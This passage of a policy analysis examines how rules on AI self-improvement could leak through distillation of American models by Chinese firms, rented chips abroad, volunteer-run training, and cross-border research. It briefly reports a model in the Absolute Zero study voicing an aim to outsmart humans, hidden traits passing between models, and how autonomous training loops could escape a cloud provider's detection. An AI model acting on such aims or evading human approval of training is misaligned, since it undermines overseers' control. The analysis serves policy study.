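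The daily research workflow is harder to classify, and it probably matters most to MiniMax's progress. The agent launches experiments, but researchers still make the critical decisions. If China adopted the sample ban word for word, MiniMax could probably keep nearly all of this workflow by having a researcher approve each new round of training.

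## Distillation of restricted models across borders

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of training models on answers from American models as well as from their own. If the accusation is true, a Chinese model could have acquired some of Claude's abilities even though its developer was not subject to any rule on how Anthropic builds Claude.

### Three ways to learn from another model

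Distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, also works when the two models belong to competitors. The most informative outputs are the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next fragment of text before picking one. If *q* is the teacher's probability for a fragment and *p* is the student's, training reduces the loss *L* = −Σ *q* ln *p*, summed over all fragments.

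Suppose a sentence begins "The doctor picked up the". The teacher gives "phone" a probability of 0.7, "chart" 0.2 and "scalpel" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.89, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 if the student matched the teacher. Training adjusts the student's score for each word in proportion to *q* − *p*, the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is +0.2 for "phone" and −0.1 for each of the others.

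A student can also train on the teacher's written text. If the teacher wrote "phone", training treats that word as certain, so the adjustments are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. One answer doesn't show that "chart" was twice as likely as "scalpel". But if the teacher answered many times, it would write "chart" in a fifth of its answers, and the average adjustment would approach the one from the full probabilities. The distiller can therefore get the same information from text, but needs more of it.

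The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes. A grade contains little information, but because the student isn't limited to imitation, it may find better answers than the teacher's own, provided the teacher can recognise them. A Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper The News describes only this form of distillation.

Training a student model to match the teacher's full output probabilities usually requires the teacher's weights and a token vocabulary that both models share. The allegations about closed models therefore concern the teacher's text and scores, which a user can get with an ordinary account.

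Stealing a model's weights yields a complete copy that works immediately, whereas a distiller gets none of the weights and must pay to train a student model that is already capable. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* blurs this difference by describing the alleged distillers as cracking into American networks, although the companies' complaints are mostly about fraudulent accounts on commercial services.

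Developers can also reach the same ability independently, by reading the same papers or having the same idea. Similar answers are weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains a lot of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, and any model trained on the web learns from some of it. Account records are better evidence, but they belong to the provider.

### What passes from model to model

Three steps matter for a national rule. An American company builds a closed model under American law, a Chinese developer trains an open-weight model partly on the closed model's answers, and the three-country team then builds a successor from the published weights.

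Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a small version of such a chain in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. They collected worked solutions to 1,000 hard questions from Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, then trained Alibaba's downloadable Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them for 26 minutes with 16 H100 chips. Qwen's score on the mathematics competition that DeepSeek and Alibaba also used rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and to 56.7 when they made it reason for longer. Gemini scored 60.0. The competition has only 30 questions, so the scores are rough, but the gain was large for so little data. The training probably taught Qwen to use mathematics it had already learned, since a thousand examples can hardly have taught it much that was new.

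An earlier experiment found much smaller gains from distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but tests of knowledge and programming showed little improvement except on tasks like those in the training data. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style more than its abilities. They were weaker than Qwen2.5, and the ChatGPT answers they were trained on contained little step-by-step reasoning.

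Distillation does not reliably transfer a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up some of its caution about toxic language, so a distilled model can learn restraint from examples in its training text. However, a distiller can remove those examples before training, and the provider's account checks do not apply to the distilled model, just as they do not apply to a downloaded one.

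Hidden traits seem to pass from one model to another through unrelated data only when both share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. An American model's hidden preferences would therefore probably not reach a Chinese model through unrelated text, but a Qwen model's might well pass to another model built on the same Qwen base.

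Publishing the Chinese model makes the next round of distillation more effective, because anyone who has its weights can compute its full probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) shows how much these can reveal. In one experiment, a small network learned to read handwritten digits from a larger network's probabilities, with every 3 removed from the small network's training images. After its bias against the missing digit was corrected, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It could do this because the larger network's probabilities had shown how much each of the other digits resembled a 3.

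### The allegations

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, 2026). On 12 February 2026, it told the House committee on China in a letter that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American work. OpenAI released the letter publicly (FDD, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*, 2026). In it, the company said Chinese developers had moved on from copying a model's reasoning to combining generated data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences (quoted in Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*).

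Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's exchanges used Claude as a grader. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

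In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's September report raised the total for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges from May to July. The periods overlap, so the two totals should not be added. The report named seven Chinese companies, including MiniMax and SenseTime. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for the other five. The figures cover different periods, so the last column shows approximate daily averages.

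| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

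Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own users' questions to Claude and showed those users its answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The exchange totals would therefore include ordinary customer requests as well as examples written for training.

In a White House memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, as AP (2026) reported. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think-tank, told a congressional committee that month that Google and xAI had made similar complaints.

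On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies claimed that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them, and that the agencies called even awareness only likely. On 30 September OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a case of distillation, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

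None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the agencies' advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusations about Kimi K3 by saying that the United States had no evidence or legal basis. It also accused the United States of applying a double standard, because many American companies, which the ministry did not name, had distilled Chinese models.

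The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument is weak if MiniMax could switch to a new model within a day. The charge of a double standard is stronger, though it doesn't affect whether the fraudulent accounts existed. Computer Weekly notes that the American developers themselves face accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

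Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners, and that it matched some of Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the dispute to whether investors will believe that Anthropic can protect its lead. The government advisory adds support, though the agencies presumably relied partly on the companies' records. The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is fairly strong, but it is less clear how much the Chinese models gained from it.

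### How much distillation explains

The American agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training excludes the cost of data it obtained through distillation.

Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Dean Ball doubted that distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. Ball co-wrote the proposal for developer-based rules and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Uren adds that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers the effect of distillation overstated and thinks that changes in training methods are making it less important.

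In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A company without a working training process for some skill can catch up quickly by copying the leader in that area. But he argues that most distillation is the fairly benign use of a model to process and refine existing data, which several companies' models can do.

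Arithmetic supports part of each view. If each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges produced 2,000 fragments of text, the total would be about 300 billion, less than 1 per cent of the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it could supply much of the post-training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples for the final supervised training of R1, and the mathematics experiment with Qwen used 1,000.

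Reinforcement learning is harder to do through another developer's model. MindStudio, a software vendor, estimates that a full run for a leading model takes tens of millions of attempts at tasks, which it considers out of reach with a few million paid requests. Alibaba's alleged total is far higher than a few million, although a single attempt by an agent can take many exchanges. A developer can also avoid this limit by having its own model make the attempts and using the teacher only to create tasks or mark answers.

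A controlled comparison would train the same model with and without the American outputs. Only the Chinese developers could do this, and they have not published one. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a cruder test. In October the company claimed they had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese models keep improving at the same pace through 2027, access to Claude probably mattered little, unless the developers are using stored data or have switched to another American model. If the lag grows, the agencies' view will look more plausible.

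### The proposed remedies

Providers can first limit who gets access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it has tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. These checks also burden the students and small companies the accounts were created for.

Providers can detect distillation by looking for large numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts. The October figures suggest that this can work, but they are Anthropic's own early results. The company estimated that its safeguards could block fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. A service with 100 million harmless requests a day could still wrongly refuse almost 100,000 of them. Detection also reduces users' privacy. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* observes that Anthropic could uncover these campaigns only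 because it can see in detail how people use Claude.

The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and never know. Anthropic had already faced this objection in June, when it announced hidden limits on some of Claude's help with AI development and gave recursive self-improvement as a reason. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) criticised a model that "silently corrupts its replies". After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised, calling the choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

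Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and that the White House plans to promote such sharing. This helps because a distiller blocked by one company can turn to another. Sharing is much less burdensome than sanctions, but it works only as well as the weakest participant's defences.

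Osmonbekov reports that existing American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April, would require the government to assess distillation campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The policy institute IAPS argues in its memo *AI Distillation Attacks* that the government also needs to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Anthropic likewise argues that distillation on this scale requires such chips.

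Sanctions might deter a company like Alibaba, which has a large business abroad, more than a start-up that earns most of its money in China. They could also prompt retaliation. Beijing warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Once a developer has published a model's weights, no remedy can remove from them what the developer gained through distillation.

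### What would leak from a self-improvement rule

If an American law stopped companies from building a successor in an autonomous loop, the only American models foreign developers could distil would be those the law allowed. ChinaTalk's argument that a slower American frontier also slows its followers therefore applies to distillation. In the earlier calculation, a follower needed roughly twice as long to catch up if it owed half its progress to the leader. That half also includes copying published methods, so the effect of distillation alone would be smaller.

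Restrictions on a model do not carry over to developers who train on its outputs. Suppose an American company had to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, but could sell access to it in the meantime. A foreign developer could train on the model's answers during the wait, and could also use it directly as a research assistant. According to Infobae, Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude in both ways, training Qwen on Claude's reasoning and using Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to research model designs and environments for reinforcement learning. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a similar account. Such help could speed up a rival's research even if the rival trained on none of Claude's text.

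The size of this leak would depend on whether the model was released before the wait ended. Companies usually test a finished model for more than 14 days before selling it, so Anthropic's present wait would normally end before the release. With a wait of 60 or 90 days, the release might well come first. A legislator could prevent the leak by delaying outside use of the model for AI research until the wait ended.

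American authorities have more power over distillation than over a downloaded model, because the closed model runs on servers whose operator must obey American law. An activity-based rule could treat the operator as taking part in a foreign training loop, or require it to refuse such work openly. The operator would still have to tell a laboratory building a frontier model from a student training a small one, and researchers may object strongly, as they did to Anthropic's attempt in June.

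## Rented computing power in third countries

A developer that distils Claude has to use an American company's servers, but one that rents chips may never deal with an American. Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents computing time from a Singaporean cloud company whose Nvidia chips are in a Malaysian data centre. It trains a model there over the internet and copies the weights home. Legislators wrote older export laws for machines that one company buys, installs and uses in one place. In this case, the customer, the cloud company, the chips and the weights can each fall under a different country's law.

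### Who can act on each part

If a Chinese customer rents computing power in a Malaysian data centre through a Singaporean cloud company, China can give orders to the customer, Singapore can demand the cloud company's records or stop it from trading, and Malaysia can inspect the data centre or shut it down. The model's weights fall under the law of any country where a copy is stored, so closing the data centre achieves little once the customer has taken them to China or published them. None of the three governments is obliged to enforce an American rule on self-improvement.

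The United States can attach conditions to chip exports, but for years those conditions did not clearly cover rental. An export sends goods, software or technical knowledge to somebody abroad, whereas a rented chip stays where it is. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

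In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the wording did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent them in nearby countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips.

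### American attempts to cover rental

The first attempt was BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that might be able to help with cyberattacks. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to the Commerce Secretary, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

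This came close to a reporting duty for training itself, but it would not have covered a Singaporean company that owned its chips and resold no American service. The proposal has apparently never become final. It rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked the one that called for the training reports in January 2025.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system issued in the last days of the Biden administration. Guidance issued at the same time warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company might still need a licence if the supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but left it unclear whether ordinary commercial training could trigger the same requirement. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*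 (2026), further guidance on 31 May 2026 confirmed that exporting advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company needs a licence wherever the company receives them. This requirement applies more clearly to chips for a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia than to chips it rents from another company.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over the rental of computing power. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* summarises the bill as extending export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection. According to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate has not passed it. The department would still have to write the restrictions, because the bill itself would not ban rental.

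Two other measures in early 2026 dealt with rental indirectly. A January rule on chip sales to China required recipients, as a licence condition, to check their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. The department also drafted a global permit system for chips but withdrew it in March, according to *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026).

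### The rule of November 2026

BIS then issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for the Senate. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it is already binding even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

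The rule counts a change in what the chips are used for as a "transfer" within the country where they are located, though it still does not call rental an export. A Malaysian operator that takes on a large Chinese customer may therefore need an American licence even though no chip has moved. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

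BIS says that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past rentals contestable. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule, because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law. A data-centre operator facing a penalty could make this argument in court.

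"Significant" appears to mean more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. WilmerHale considers this low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

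However, the limit is high for a rule on self-improvement. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 760 chips would need about 380 days to reach 10^25 operations, but they could finish a post-training round of 5 × 10^22 operations in about two days. The three-country team's single server, even with eight of the newer B300 chips, would be at about 4 per cent of the limit. The rule also refers to companies and their parents. The team is five people without a company, so its two Chinese members would probably not bring it under the rule.

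Above the limit, the rule covers almost any use. A data centre would need a licence to serve a Chinese company that was answering customers' questions, but not an American company that was running an autonomous training loop. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so it could conceivably make human approval of training a condition, but the rule does not require that.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removed a control on exporting model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced, and a related provision for some weights made abroad. American export law now regulates rented chips more extensively than the models customers produce with them.

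### Chinese companies training abroad

Press reports, mostly citing unnamed sources, describe several Chinese companies training models on rented computing power abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives. The drives held data for training a model on about 300 rented servers, and the engineers' employer planned to bring the finished model back to China. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training new models in South-East Asian data centres. A year later, Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules, according to a Reuters report described in The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

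The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, which suggests that these were not isolated cases. But they are examples of ordinary training, and none of the reports describes an agent choosing and running the rounds.

### Megaspeed

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that operates data centres in Malaysia and was a major Nvidia customer. The American government suspects it of helping China obtain restricted chips. That would be smuggling or unlawful supply, which is different from renting out chips that stay in Malaysia.

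The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed an investigation in a joint statement. They said that Commerce began looking into possible export violations in 2024 and that a criminal investigation followed in 2025, after officials had visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. They also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list by June 2025. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

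The public evidence for the espionage claim is weaker. On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). He later acknowledged an affair, but that does not show that she was a spy or that she influenced his lobbying on chip sales. Beijing denies the claim, and NPR has not been able to verify it.

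*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List on 23 November. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American goods to companies on the list. The department can list a company on much less proof than a conviction requires, and as of early December no court appears to have found that Megaspeed broke the law.

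Congress acted without waiting for a court ruling. Mike Johnson, the Speaker, who had opposed a moratorium on AI development, said there was a "developing consensus" on limiting China's access to chips. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep them in, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One of the measures, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would in its revised form permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips, Lau and colleagues report. Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to track the location of their chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

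Tracking would help against smuggling because it shows whether a chip has left Malaysia, but it cannot show who is using the chip remotely or for what purpose. The scandal has therefore given Congress a reason to tighten controls on both smuggling and remote use, although the accusation against Megaspeed is mainly about smuggling.

### What a cloud company could see

Enforcing a law against autonomous training loops would require someone to detect them, and the company renting out the chips is well placed to try. It knows how many chips a customer uses and when, how much electricity they draw, how much data goes in and out, and who pays, but it usually does not see what the customer's software is doing. The table compares how three kinds of work would typically look to the company.

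| Trace | Serving a model to users | Ordinary post-training | Autonomous training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Months, with busy and quiet hours | Hours to weeks | Many runs in succession, often with short gaps |
| Chips | One server or many, depending on demand | From one chip to thousands | The same, plus some for the agent if it runs there |
| Traffic | A steady stream of requests and answers | Data in at the start, weights out at the end, heavy traffic between chips | The same, plus calls to an outside model if the agent runs elsewhere |
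| Payment | Regular | By the hour or for a reserved period | By the hour or for a reserved period |
| Honest description | Running a chatbot | Improving a model | Improving a model |

A provider could often tell whether a customer was training a model or serving it to users. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model generates thousands of answers between updates to its weights, which resembles serving. Network traffic can also mislead, because customers can bring in training data without a large upload, as the engineers who carried theirs to Malaysia in suitcases did.

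Distinguishing a loop from other post-training is much harder. The legal difference is whether a person approved the next round, and approval doesn't change how much electricity a chip draws. Ordinary scheduling software can also start a run at three in the morning, seconds after the last one, so suspicious timing isn't proof of a loop. The three-country team has members in North America and China, so somebody could be awake to approve a round at almost any hour.

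The experiments described earlier would have been hard to spot from the amount of computing power they used. Each agent in the post-training benchmark used a single chip for less than a day, and Amazon's agents used clusters for no longer than an ordinary research project might.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's customers train models and 20 of them run forbidden loops. A detector that caught 90 per cent of the loops and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would flag 18 guilty customers and about 200 innocent ones. The provider would then have to question all of them or look inside their rented machines.

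### Asking who and asking what

Identity checks would still help, because a verified name lets a provider refuse a sanctioned company and gives an investigator someone to question. When BIS asked cloud companies before its 2024 proposal, their practices varied, but they normally required little more than an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters doubted that identity checks would bring even these benefits, because determined offenders know how to avoid them.

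But knowing who a customer is does not reveal how they will use the chips. The 2024 proposal tried to address this by requiring reports on training, and it left cloud companies to work out whether a customer might be training a large model, as Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* points out. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty would have applied when a provider had "knowledge", including awareness of a high probability inferred from wilful blindness. In the department's example, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on the provider's machines. That case is easy because the customer has stated its purpose, which someone renting chips by the hour need not do.

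The new rule is mainly about ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including whether persons in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping anything.

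The rule takes purpose into account only in one exemption. No licence is needed for computing power that serves only systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement. A self-improvement law could use a similar declaration. Customers would state whether an AI system may start new rounds of training without a person's approval, and a false answer would be an offence. This would cost little, and the five researchers, who mean no harm, might well answer truthfully. If someone lied, prosecutors would have the false statement in writing. However, the declaration would not stop a customer who was willing to lie and expected nobody to check.

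A threshold on computing power would exempt small customers from the paperwork, but it would also exempt most of the self-improvement loops that researchers have published so far. A lower threshold would cover thousands of laboratories and companies whose work raises no concern. Counting a customer's use over a year would help cover loops run in repeated small rounds, but only if the customer stayed with one provider or providers shared their records.

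Audits would better establish whether a person had approved each round. An inspector could usually tell from the agent's instructions and the training logs, unless the customer had falsified them. The draft export rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March would have required operators of medium-sized installations to disclose how they used the installations, and their customers to let in American inspectors, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft was meant to verify export conditions, but a government could require similar access to check how people train models.

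The same inspector might see a hospital's patient records or a company's unreleased model. When the Commerce Department first consulted on identity checks in 2021, some commenters asked it to respect European and Californian privacy law, even though those checks covered only the customer's identity. Auditors could intrude less by reading only records of when each run began and who approved it, but they would then have to trust the customer to have kept complete records.

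Trade would suffer as well. According to BIS, most commenters in the 2021 consultation worried that identity checks would be costly. Some also warned that a separate power in the plan, to block or restrict certain foreign customers' accounts, would drive business to providers outside the United States. If only American cloud companies had to ask about training, customers who objected could switch to a foreign provider. A condition attached to the chips would be harder to avoid, since it would still apply if their owner were Malaysian or Brazilian, but it would also require foreign governments to accept American supervision of businesses in their countries.

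### Training on volunteers' machines

All these measures assume a data centre with an operator. But some groups have trained models on volunteers' machines in many countries, connected over the ordinary internet.

Chips in one building normally exchange corrections to the model after every training step, which would be too slow over the internet. A model with 72 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, is 144 gigabytes and would take about 19 minutes to send at one gigabit a second. Distributed projects therefore let each site train its own copy for many steps and then share a compressed summary of what changed. If the summary is a hundredth the size of the model, sending it takes about 12 seconds.

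As of spring 2026, the largest model known to have been trained this way was Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion fragments of text. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and participants earned digital tokens for useful work. Volunteers are still a long way from building a frontier model from scratch. By the usual estimate, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is about a twentieth of the European Union's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's.

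Developers may not need to rent a large cluster. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does, because each machine can attempt problems alone and send back only the answers. In 2025 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from a downloadable Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. Contributors in various countries generated the attempts, while a central group of machines updated the weights. The result was only slightly better than the original, but the project combined a Chinese model, an American organiser and foreign hardware without a large rented cluster.

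If an AI agent directed such a project, a state would struggle to find anyone to hold responsible. No single company rents out the chips, so the November rule's limit on what a data centre provides to Chinese companies would not apply. Each participant does a small share of the work and may not know whether a person approved the latest round. In a design like Covenant-72B's, every participant also holds a copy of the weights during training, so seizing one machine would not stop the run.

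Such projects are at least easy to notice, because they have to recruit strangers and usually publish their progress. A government could act against an organiser in its territory, or against the central machines in a design like INTELLECT-2's. If the organisers lived abroad and the software needed no central machine, the government could forbid its own residents to take part, but the remaining participants could continue more slowly without them.

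## Research projects with members in several countries

Academic co-authors choose one another, put their names on the result and usually explain how to repeat it, whereas volunteers who lend their machines to a training run may never learn each other's names. Several recent papers on models that train themselves or other models have authors at both Chinese and American institutions, which makes the three-country team more plausible.

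### Models that set their own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on exercises the models wrote themselves. Seven of the eleven authors worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and two at Pennsylvania State University.

The model generates a short program and an input, and ordinary software runs the program to get the correct output. The model must then work out the missing part, which can be the output, a suitable input, or the program. A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The model also earns a reward for setting the exercise. This reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of its attempts that succeed, but it is 0 if all of them succeed or all fail. For example, the model earns 0.75 for setting an exercise that it solves a quarter of the time.

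Training with Absolute Zero Reasoner raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The 3-billion-weight version gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-weight version gained about 13, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gained 3.2. The largest run needs eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to SourcePulse's *Absolute-Zero-Reasoner by LeapLabTHU*.

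During training, the Llama model generated a statement that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. One strange sentence from a small model is weak evidence that it had a plan, but outsiders know about the sentence only because the team published it. *Absolute Zero* appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and the team released its code, models and training logs.

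A few months after the first version of that paper appeared, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used that method as a baseline for its own. The researchers worked at Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle and at three American universities: Washington University in St. Louis, the University of Maryland and the University of Texas at Dallas. The project's foreign link was Tencent, which has its headquarters in Shenzhen.

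R-Zero makes two models from one downloaded model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each of them ten times. Nobody supplies correct answers, so the Solver's most common answer to each question is treated as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 for a question on which five of the ten answers agree and 0.2 for one on which nine agree. The Solver then trains on the questions where between three and seven answers agreed, and the cycle starts again.

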